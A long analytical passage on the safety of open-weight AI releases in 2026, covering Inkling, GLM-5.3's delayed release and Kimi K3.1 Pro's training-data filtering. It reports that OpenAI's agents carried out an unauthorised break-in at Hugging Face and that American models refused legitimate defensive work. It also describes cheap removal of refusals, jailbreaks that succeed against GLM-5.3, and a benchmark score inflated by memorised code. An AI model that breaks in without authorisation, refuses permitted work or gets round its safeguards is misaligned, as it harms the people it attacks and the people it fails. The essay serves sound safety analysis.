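Thinking Machines published no scores from its CBRN or cyber tests. It did not name the open-weight models it used as the baseline, though they were probably the rivals in its general comparison. It also did not explain how it suppressed the refusals, what data and computing it used, or how much more the altered models could do. It did not say whether it suppressed the rivals' refusals as well, which would have made the comparison fairer than OpenAI's.

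The day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies, and he found almost nothing of interest in the even shorter document on training data. He was writing about the documentation in general, but its brevity weakens the safety argument most. OpenAI's fuller results let outsiders see that gpt-oss outperformed its open rivals at laboratory troubleshooting. If Inkling had a similar lead in one area, its published results would not show it.

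The general benchmarks partly make up for this. A model that trails in coding, science and command-line work is unlikely to lead in hacking. This inference makes the company's conclusion plausible, but it is based on the published scores and depends little on the three kinds of safety evidence.

### Why the comparison was not enough

The company called it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability. It therefore also considered whether Inkling could make harmful capability meaningfully easier to use because it handles several kinds of input, can be customised, or is accessible.

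The reasoning is sound. Suppose two open models are equally good at finding flaws in software, but one needs a rack of data-centre chips and the other runs on a laptop. If only the first exists, publishing the second doesn't raise the highest ability available, but it lets many more people use that ability in private. Comparing test scores would not show this change, as Wallace and colleagues had recognised with gpt-oss.

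For the Inkling releases, this extra question mattered most for accessibility. Inkling needs four Nvidia B300 chips even in compressed form. The smaller model, Inkling-Small, needs one, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Inkling-Small at 40 on its index of general ability, one point below Inkling, and knew of no open model of the same size or smaller that scored higher.

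For Inkling-Small, the company changed the comparison to models nearer its size. Inkling-Small beat all five open-weight rivals on several tests of agents, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it scored 64.7% and the best rival scored 63.7%. This was a small advance over models that need similar hardware, but no advance over GLM-5.2, which scored 82.7% and is missing from this second comparison. Even the small advance was probably too small to matter, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is only slightly larger, also scored 40 on the index. Thinking Machines still stated its conclusion about material uplift in the same words for Inkling and Inkling-Small, although the question of accessibility was quite different for each.

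That question became more pressing in November, when the company released a model that runs on a laptop. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model solved 48.2% of the software tasks in a benchmark called DeepSWE, more than any other open model with under 100 billion parameters. Larger open models solve over 70%, so whether Inkling 2 Mini added anything to what an attacker could already do depends on whether the attacker can afford more than a laptop. Many can, because anyone with a credit card can rent chips by the hour, though the rental company may then learn who is using them.

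Customisation is harder to assess. Thinking Machines designed Inkling for people to retrain, so tests of the released version are even less informative than usual. At the launch, the company showed Inkling writing and running its own fine-tuning job, which turned it into a model that never used the letter "e". The task was trivial, and the job ran on Tinker, where the company can watch what customers do. But the attacker OpenAI imagined needed expertise in machine learning, and a model that can manage its own retraining reduces the expertise required. Other open models could perhaps do the same, but Thinking Machines does not report having compared them on this.

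Existing open models were already ahead of Inkling on images. OpenAI had argued that a text-only model is less useful in a laboratory. Thinking Machines could not use that argument for Inkling, but neither could the developer of Kimi K2.6, which scored higher on questions about pictures. For audio, however, Thinking Machines gave no scores for any open rival of Inkling, and Inkling-Small beat the one open rival with scores, MiMo V2.5, on all three tests. Speech may matter for fraud or manipulation, but it is difficult to think of a severe biological or cyber attack that it would make much easier.

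### A proposal to widen access in stages

Inkling was an easy case because better open models already existed. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* also considers models that no existing open model surpasses. Thinking Machines cited Anthropic's hosted Claude Mythos Preview as an example of what is coming. Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working exploits without human guidance. Thinking Machines doubted that indiscriminately publishing the weights of such models would be safe.

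The company proposed two questions for every release. The first is whether the model is safe, which covers the harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. The second is whether the surrounding "ecosystem" is ready, meaning mainly the people who would have to deal with misuse, such as organisations that patch their systems or catch attacks in progress, and researchers who build defensive tools.

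These defenders need capable models to prepare with, but every widening of access also reaches more people who might do harm. Thinking Machines would therefore widen access gradually:

1. Selected defenders use the model on the company's servers and look for weaknesses to patch.
2. Vetted defenders also fine-tune it there, for example to build software that finds flaws or blocks misuse.
3. Vetted safety researchers study the model's internals.
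4. The public uses a monitored version.
5. The company publishes the weights.

The list is a simplification, since the company does not treat the stages as a fixed sequence or assume that every model will reach the last one. At each point it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it can withdraw access at any stage before the last. It argues that hosted fine-tuning preserves most of the benefits of openness, though it has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells that service. The claim is still reasonable for a business that wants to adapt a model, but not for a hospital that cannot send its data elsewhere.

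In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for research on open-weight safety, including ways to advance defensive skills faster than offensive ones.

### What would justify the irreversible stage

The company's list of open questions includes what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, how to treat uncertainty, what should halt progress, and how to measure the readiness of defenders. It plans to publish a fuller framework with conditions for stopping.

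The rule of choosing the most open option the evidence supports works well while the company can reverse its choice. It can open a monitored service on moderately good evidence, because if people misuse the model it can restrict access the same day. Publishing the weights on equally good evidence would be much riskier, so this last stage needs a higher standard than the others, and the rule does not include one.

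The earlier stages would also produce less relevant evidence than they seem to. Monitored public use can reveal common abuses such as scams, but little about someone planning a biological attack, who has every reason to avoid a service that keeps logs and wait for the download. A trial period with no sign of serious misuse is therefore weak evidence that the weights would be safe. Hosted fine-tuning is more informative because vetted researchers can try hard to make the model dangerous and measure how far they get, without relying on attackers to reveal themselves.

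Readiness is easier to demonstrate against some threats than others. For hacking, a developer could use the model to find flaws in widely used software, report them, and check how many systems have installed the repairs before publishing the model. This would not cover flaws that only a retrained version could find. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch, and a few months' warning would do little to protect the public from a new pathogen. For biological risk, the case for the last stage would have to rest almost entirely on evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, with a fine-tuned version staying well below a threshold the developer had set beforehand.

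Thinking Machines observes that a model held back today can become less risky as the ecosystem changes. This could happen because defenders improve, which reduces the harm the model can do, or because a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model, which reduces only the marginal risk of publishing this one. A developer that released its model for the second reason would again be relying on the comparison with existing models that it had called insufficient.

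### The first staged release

Thinking Machines applied the approach to its next model on 5 November 2026, making it available on Tinker with closed weights. The company said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming. Z.AI similarly held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

Letting the public use a hosted model before outside testers have finished is defensible, since the company could still withdraw it. Naming the week of publication in advance is harder to justify if the test results are supposed to decide whether the weights are released. The company made the release depend on the tests being completed, but did not say which results would stop it. A week is also too short for most organisations to find and fix flaws in their systems. They may not have needed that week, because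 stronger hosted models had been available to defenders for months, in which case the staged release did little to prepare them.

Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) scored the model at 31 on a new and harder version of its index, 18 points above its predecessor, Inkling-Small, and expected it to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. Its score on a test of automating office tasks rose from 5% to 46%. Thinking Machines could still have called it unexceptional among open models, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat it on most of the coding results the company published. Comparing it with existing open models would have led to much the same conclusion as in July, even though the company's models had become far more capable in a little over three months.

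## GLM-5.3: a two-week delay for a model with frontier hacking ability

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. It cited safety, saying the model had become unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Thinking Machines could defend releasing Inkling by pointing to stronger open models, and OpenAI could defend releasing gpt-oss by pointing to a threshold the model had not reached. Neither defence suited GLM-5.3, which outside testers soon ranked above every earlier open-weight model for hacking.

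### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.AI had published the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June without any such delay. CAISI finished testing it on 8 July and judged its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February. According to the agency's full report, GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to make software do something its owner does not want. They also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did.

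Within days, criminal hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. A security consultant who had seen the discussions told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits found in real attacks "just aren't that good".

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, every improvement came from *post-training*, the stage in which a developer teaches a finished base model to carry out tasks. The company wrote that as it did more post-training, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the newsletter The Batch, explains that Z.AI deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend its skill at exploiting them to grow so much. GLM-5.2's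 weights were already public when Z.AI got these gains from the same base, so the gains are relevant to how much a fine-tuning test before release can rule out.

### What Z.AI did during the delay

Z.AI gave selected security partners early access while it finished its assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters listed three kinds of protection: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. As with other open-weight models, none of these would stop someone who downloaded and retrained the weights. Z.AI also promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, but it could enforce that only on its own service unless it removed those abilities from the published weights. Later tests showed that the weights still had them.

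Much of the defensive work came before the announcement. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.AI, working with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, had found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. With the announcement, Z.AI launched a service that scans code for flaws, and Open Source Shield, a programme that audits selected open-source projects.

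Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. The delay did not apply to a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which Z.AI published under the MIT licence while the main model's weights were still pending. Z.AI's reported hacking scores were for the main model, so they do not show whether Flash needed the same delay.

The licence for the main model lets anyone run, fine-tune and modify it, with one exception. Companies that sell access to the model and have annual revenue above $10 billion must first pass a Z.AI security review, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an Italian site's account of the terms. These companies need such a rule least, because they can monitor their customers and have reputations to protect. The rule doesn't cover a criminal running the model privately, who would ignore it even if it did.

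Z.AI's model card includes hacking scores and a description of how the company ran the tests. It includes no findings from the two-week assessment and no results from testing a version fine-tuned for harm, although Z.AI's framework with Concordia AI calls for estimating what a well-resourced actor could extract from the model. The delay gave Z.AI time to run such a test, but the model card does not show whether it did.

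### Level at finding flaws, behind at exploiting them

Z.AI compared GLM-5.3 with the strongest hosted models, including Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
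| ExploitBench: attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks built within two hours | 29 | 36 | 105 | 216 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: attacks built within six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 | 247 |

The widely reported CyberGym result is poor evidence that GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5. The lead of 0.7 percentage points is about 11 of the test's 1,507 tasks, and the margin of error on a single run is nearly two points either way. Z.AI ran GLM-5.3 with no time limit and did not say what conditions applied to Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

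CyberGym also tests only the beginning of an attack. The model has to trigger an error to show that a flaw is real, and most errors are of no use to an attacker. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), posted four days after the announcement, cites the paper that introduced CyberGym. The researchers behind that paper got 759 crashes from real software, checked them by hand, and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

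The exploitation tests separate the models much better. GLM-5.2 is within seven points of Mythos 5 on CyberGym but scores less than a third as high on ExploitBench. On both exploitation tests, GLM-5.3 scores about midway between GLM-5.2 and Mythos 5 or lower, and with six hours on ExploitGym it built roughly half as many attacks as Mythos 5. The same results look much worse for the release when GLM-5.3 is compared with another open-weight model. In two hours, it built almost three times as many attacks as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had led open-weight models on exploitation.

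American and British government testers evaluated Kimi K3 in July, before its weights came out, using ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any code they choose in the program. The best hosted models, tested without safeguards, achieved it about 20 times on average. When Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 in October, the model achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks. An attacker who wanted a private model had therefore gained an ability that no earlier open-weight model was known to have.

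### How a test almost missed the ability

The Japanese institute nearly reported the opposite, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on the evaluation. On 2 October, the institute published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with two Claude models and concluded that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then, GLM-5.3 had been public for about a month. The institute repeated the test with GLM-5.3, which averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2.

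The logs showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores an attack. The testers changed three settings, mainly related to whether the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and reran the test. This time GLM-5.3 scored 8.34, GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, and Claude Opus 4.8, included for comparison, scored 5.22. Running all 41 tasks cost about $680.

A developer that had stopped after the first run could have used its score of under 4% to support a false inability argument. The institute noticed the problem because the score was surprising and other testers had reported high ones. If nobody else has tested a model, a low score might not surprise anyone. Z.AI's own result was equivalent to about 8.7 points and CAISI's to about 9.8, though CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task.

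The institute also qualified the higher score. It tested V8 without the *sandbox* that confines a web page in a real browser, so taking control of V8 is not the same as taking control of someone's computer. The flaws were already public, and the model may have seen explanations of them in training.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training. A model that has memorized the original code can spot the change without working out why it is dangerous, so tests built on public code can overstate a model's skill at finding new flaws.

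Memory is less likely to explain Irregular's other result. The firm tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks that required it to choose a route through a network, coordinate several machines and recover from failures. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that it trailed the leading closed models. In OpenAI's tests a year earlier, the fine-tuned gpt-oss could not break into even an easy practice network without hints.

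### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

The most alarming assessment came from a competitor on 29 September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had announced in April and given only to selected defenders. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, and that on a second set of 100 tasks the rates were 4% for GLM-5.3, 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for GLM-5.2.

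These gaps are too small to show that either model was better. This does not contradict Z.AI's figures, because Mythos 5 is a later and stronger model than Mythos Preview. An index kept by the research group Epoch AI gives a similar result. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's Barry ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, at about the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

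Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks but never got past those of the protected Claude models. They concluded that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do. Anthropic sells a rival product and had argued for restricting such models, so readers might discount its tone, but its measurements agree with CAISI's. The post quotes CAISI as ranking GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Stronger refusals would mainly have protected Z.AI's hosted service, however, because removing them from the downloaded model costs about $1,200, according to Vonk.

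### What two weeks could achieve

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. The benefit of the delay therefore had to come from what defenders did before the release. Hugging Face's page for the model has since shown more than 410,000 downloads in a month.

Two weeks is enough to fix some of the flaws the partners had already found. But that is little time for 269 projects, many run by volunteers, and for the companies that then have to install the fixes. Before GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic had given selected defenders nearly five months with Mythos Preview, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. For organisations in that programme, two more weeks with a slightly weaker model cannot have added much.

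GLM-5.3 was more useful to defenders whom Anthropic had left out. Z.AI argued that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed providers should not decide who gets them. In July, for example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. American models had refused to help because their guardrails did not distinguish the company's defensive work from an attack. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but Papadatos, a critic, called this claim overstated.

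This argument from benefits holds only if GLM-5.3 helps defenders more than it helps attackers, which Z.AI did not try to measure. Unlike the usual safety arguments, it does not depend on the model being harmless or no better than existing open models. The argument is not enough by itself to show why the weights had to be public so soon, since a hosted scanning service would already have helped most maintainers, though not a company that, like Hugging Face, needed to keep attack data on its own machines.

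Wagner, the Concordia AI researcher whom Reuters interviewed, was more impressed. To his knowledge, Z.AI was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly justify delaying the weights on safety grounds, and he thought this showed that risk management in China was becoming more sophisticated. He was not a neutral observer, since Concordia had helped write Z.AI's framework, but he was right about the precedent. DeepSeek had released V3.2 eight months earlier without mentioning any safety tests, whereas Z.AI said publicly that its model was dangerous enough to hold back. In October Moonshot took a different precaution, removing cyberattack material from a model's training data.

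OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the opposite view. On 17 August he wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but his post linked to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* pointed out. His prediction was specific enough to check, but OpenAI, which restricts its strongest cyber abilities to trusted defenders, had a commercial reason to warn against a free competitor. Its own agents had also just caused the Hugging Face break-in.

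### Epoch AI and the patch gap

In October, Epoch AI tested one way the model might help attackers. When a developer repairs a flaw in open-source software, the repair often appears in the public code before users receive it. During this interval, called the *patch gap*, anyone who works out what the repair is for can attack users who do not have it yet. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tries to make such repairs harder to recognize by describing them as ordinary improvements.

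In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 some simple tools, a version of Firefox and whatever information was public on the day that version came out. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version and took 12 in the fastest case. Computing cost about $1,000 per version.

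That price does not include preparation. Epoch spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic offline environment. Some of that total paid for research an attacker would not need, but an attacker with little money still could not have got the same result in September for just $1,000. Epoch spent another $100,000 or so trying to hack Google Chrome and did not succeed.

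Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.AI itself, and no provider refused or intervened. They had described the task as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. So the protections Z.AI had spent two weeks strengthening did not stop the attack, even on its own service. Had Z.AI kept the weights closed, the same attack would probably still have worked, at least until someone noticed and tightened the monitoring.

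The result also shows a limit of any single delay. All six versions of Firefox came out after GLM-5.3's weights. Defenders who had repaired every known flaw in August would still have been exposed to the flaws that became known in September, and each public repair gave attackers a new clue. Mozilla now updates Firefox weekly, and Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. They advise developers to keep security repairs private until they are ready to ship them. This would protect users for longer than a two-week delay, whichever model an attacker had.

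The study also helped defenders. The attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

### Did the release prove tolerable?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought by early October that the fears had been exaggerated. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that little had visibly changed in the month or more since its weights became public. Even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April, he wrote, "the world would have been more or less fine". He expected that there would have been more cyber incidents in that case, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. As of 6 October, according to *GLM-5.3*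 (Blanco, 2026), nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

Some people did predict a disaster if criminals got hold of such a model, and a month without one is evidence against the most extreme version of that prediction. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that attacks would become cheaper and more common, because serious intrusions often take months to discover. Attacks are also hardest to trace to open-weight models, because developers can't monitor the copies other people run. The lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 may therefore be partly a result of the lost monitoring that worries its critics.

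Many critical flaws in widely used software were then disclosed in what some called "Black October", including PHP2Shell and flaws in GitLab, a platform for developing code. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and gave more credit to those who had warned of a period of instability. He cited Epoch's Firefox study as a reason for calm, because an attacker with a working exploit still needs to get victims to a malicious page.

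The October disclosures are weak evidence about GLM-5.3 in either direction. Disclosures usually come from defenders who found a flaw and reported it, and they do not show which model the defenders used, if any. Defenders had been searching with Mythos Preview since April, and with other hosted models, so a wave of discoveries was likely even if Z.AI had never published anything. Lambert also mentioned a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, but noted that the industry has a long history of such hacks.

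OpenAI's own agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in, so it shows how dangerous AI hacking can be but not what publishing weights adds to that danger. In August, Axios reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model. The Japanese institute gives a more relevant example, a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model on cloud machines they had taken over. This shows that criminals use such models, but not that GLM-5.3 let them do anything new.

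Before GLM-5.3 appeared, some security writers had already concluded that arguing over access was a distraction. In June, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that they no longer believed anyone could keep these abilities from malicious users. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, also wanted the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models. They were probably right that the abilities would spread. But GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits in Anthropic's tests, while GLM-5.2 could not build any. Z.AI's decision on when to publish GLM-5.3 therefore still affected how long defenders had before anyone could privately run a model with that ability.

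## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing training data on cyberattacks before release

Z.AI found that GLM-5.3 had become unexpectedly good at hacking and delayed releasing the weights. In October 2026, Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, saw the same ability growing in its next model and tried to make the weights themselves less capable by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. Outsiders know of no comparable step by Moonshot for the previous model, Kimi K3.

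### Kimi K3: government tests four days before the weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised the weights by 27 July and said it was settling technical details with the firms that would host the model and with open-source maintainers. The 11-day wait was almost as long as Z.AI's, but the reason Moonshot gave was a smooth launch rather than safety. Moonshot met the date, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that it published all 2.8 trillion parameters under a modified MIT licence, with a technical report.

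The most useful evidence about the danger came from the British and American government testers, who published joint results on 23 July. Besides the browser exploits that K3 never completed, they tested the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the testers estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

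CAISI (2026) concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The test used a simulated network with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it provides little evidence about attacks on well-guarded companies. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

These results supported a release only if K3 should be compared with the best hosted models. CAISI named GLM-5.2 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model of June, and K3 beat it on both tests. An attacker who wanted a private model therefore gained a more capable one on 27 July, the release date Moonshot had fixed before the testers reported. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the British institute's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of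 misuse".

The Decoder also linked K3's weakness at exploits to an accusation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios, who said that Moonshot had trained K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable. If he was right, Fable's safeguards could explain the weakness. They restrict help with hacking, so Fable's answers would have contained few exploits for K3 to learn from. This would have unintentionally had a similar effect to the filtering Moonshot later did.

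### What Moonshot removed, and why

Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights in early November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks.

As that training grew, so did the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general data for *mid-training* and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Mid-training comes between the first training on huge amounts of text and the later training on tasks. Moonshot removed both the security material and the security tasks but kept the general coding tasks. Maier adds that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. This seems inconsistent with including security tasks in the training,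 unless those tasks were defensive, such as finding and repairing flaws.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a marginal-risk argument, despite the word "absolute", because it would permit any level of hacking ability that closed models had already passed. It also compares K3.1 Pro with hosted models, which is the most favorable baseline for Moonshot.

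Moonshot also argued that open weights help organisations inspect their own software, especially old code that rarely gets a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually. It may have had a legal motive too. A week before the launch, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find flaws. The rules were only a draft, but they gave Moonshot, a Chinese company about to publish a strong hacking model worldwide, good reason to show restraint.

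### How much the filter removed

Moonshot used its own test of exploit development to measure the effect. Maier explains that the tasks use recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's defences switched on. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. Moonshot keeps the test private, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

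Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four scores:

| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, open-weight | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filter | 90.5% | 19 |

The filter's share of the improvement follows directly:

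rise without the filter = 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 percentage points

removed by the filter = 90.5 − 81.0 = 9.5 percentage points

9.5 ÷ 57.2 ≈ 17%

So the filter removed about a sixth of the gain from the new training, and the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3.

Even that sixth is uncertain. All four scores exactly fit a test with 21 tasks, though 42 or 63 would fit as well. If there were 21, the filter's whole measured effect is two tasks, a difference that could easily come from training the same model twice or just running the test again. The rise from K3's 7 tasks to 17 is far too large to explain this way.

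However, the percentages may understate the filter's effect, because the unfiltered model scored near the top of the scale and three attempts give a weaker model extra chances. If every task were equally hard, the success rate on a single attempt would be about 54% without the filter, 43% with it, and 13% for K3, so the filter would have removed a little over a quarter of the rise from K3. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so this is only a rough correction. A test with harder tasks would measure the effect better.

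DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's score matters more for the release decision than Moonshot's comparison with closed models. K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on this test without the filter, but it scored lower with it. If that ordering held generally, the filter would have kept the release from advancing what open-weight models could do. However, if the test has 21 tasks, each of these gaps is only one task.

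Moonshot could also have tested whether an attacker can train the ability back. It had the removed data and an unfiltered version for comparison, so it could have retrained the released model and recorded how much work it took to return to 90.5%. Neither Maier, who goes through the cyber section closely, nor Constantin mentions such an experiment. Without one, the 81.0% applies only to the model as downloaded.

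### Why missing knowledge can outlast a refusal

Removing a trained refusal takes little work because the knowledge is still in the weights. If the model was never trained on data about cyberattacks, an attacker has to find and prepare that data, then pay to train the model on it.

The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how strictly they removed text relevant to biological weapons. They flagged documents using a list of technical terms, and in some versions they then used a small language model to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

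The strictly filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on biothreat text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models resisted this substantially, and the researchers estimated that they did so for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards had been added after training.

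That is much stronger protection than trained refusals offer, but the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt, as a search tool would. A determined user with good reference material can therefore make up for some of what the model lacks. The experiment also used small models, about a four-hundredth of K3.1 Pro's size, and measured answers to questions rather than help with a real task.

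Later experiments suggest that model size need not be a problem for filtering. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models. In the largest, it reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have.

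A cheaper approach is *unlearning*, in which the developer tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, but it has a poor record. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost, then tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had more success by steering biology knowledge during training into a set of parameters that they could delete afterwards. Restoring the knowledge then took seven times as many steps as after a standard unlearning method.

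OpenAI's results with gpt-oss are compatible with those of *Deep Ignorance*, though they look like evidence against filtering. OpenAI halved several general biology datasets, which had little visible effect once the researchers removed the model's refusals. A model can still learn a fact from half as many documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on a narrow subject. OpenAI's model also had a browser, and *Deep Ignorance* found filtering weakest in that situation. Together, the results suggest that a partial filter may achieve very little.

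Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3 and removed material only from the later stages of training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the first day. K3.1 Pro therefore presumably retained whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training text. An attacker retraining K3.1 Pro would be adding to that knowledge rather than starting from nothing.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

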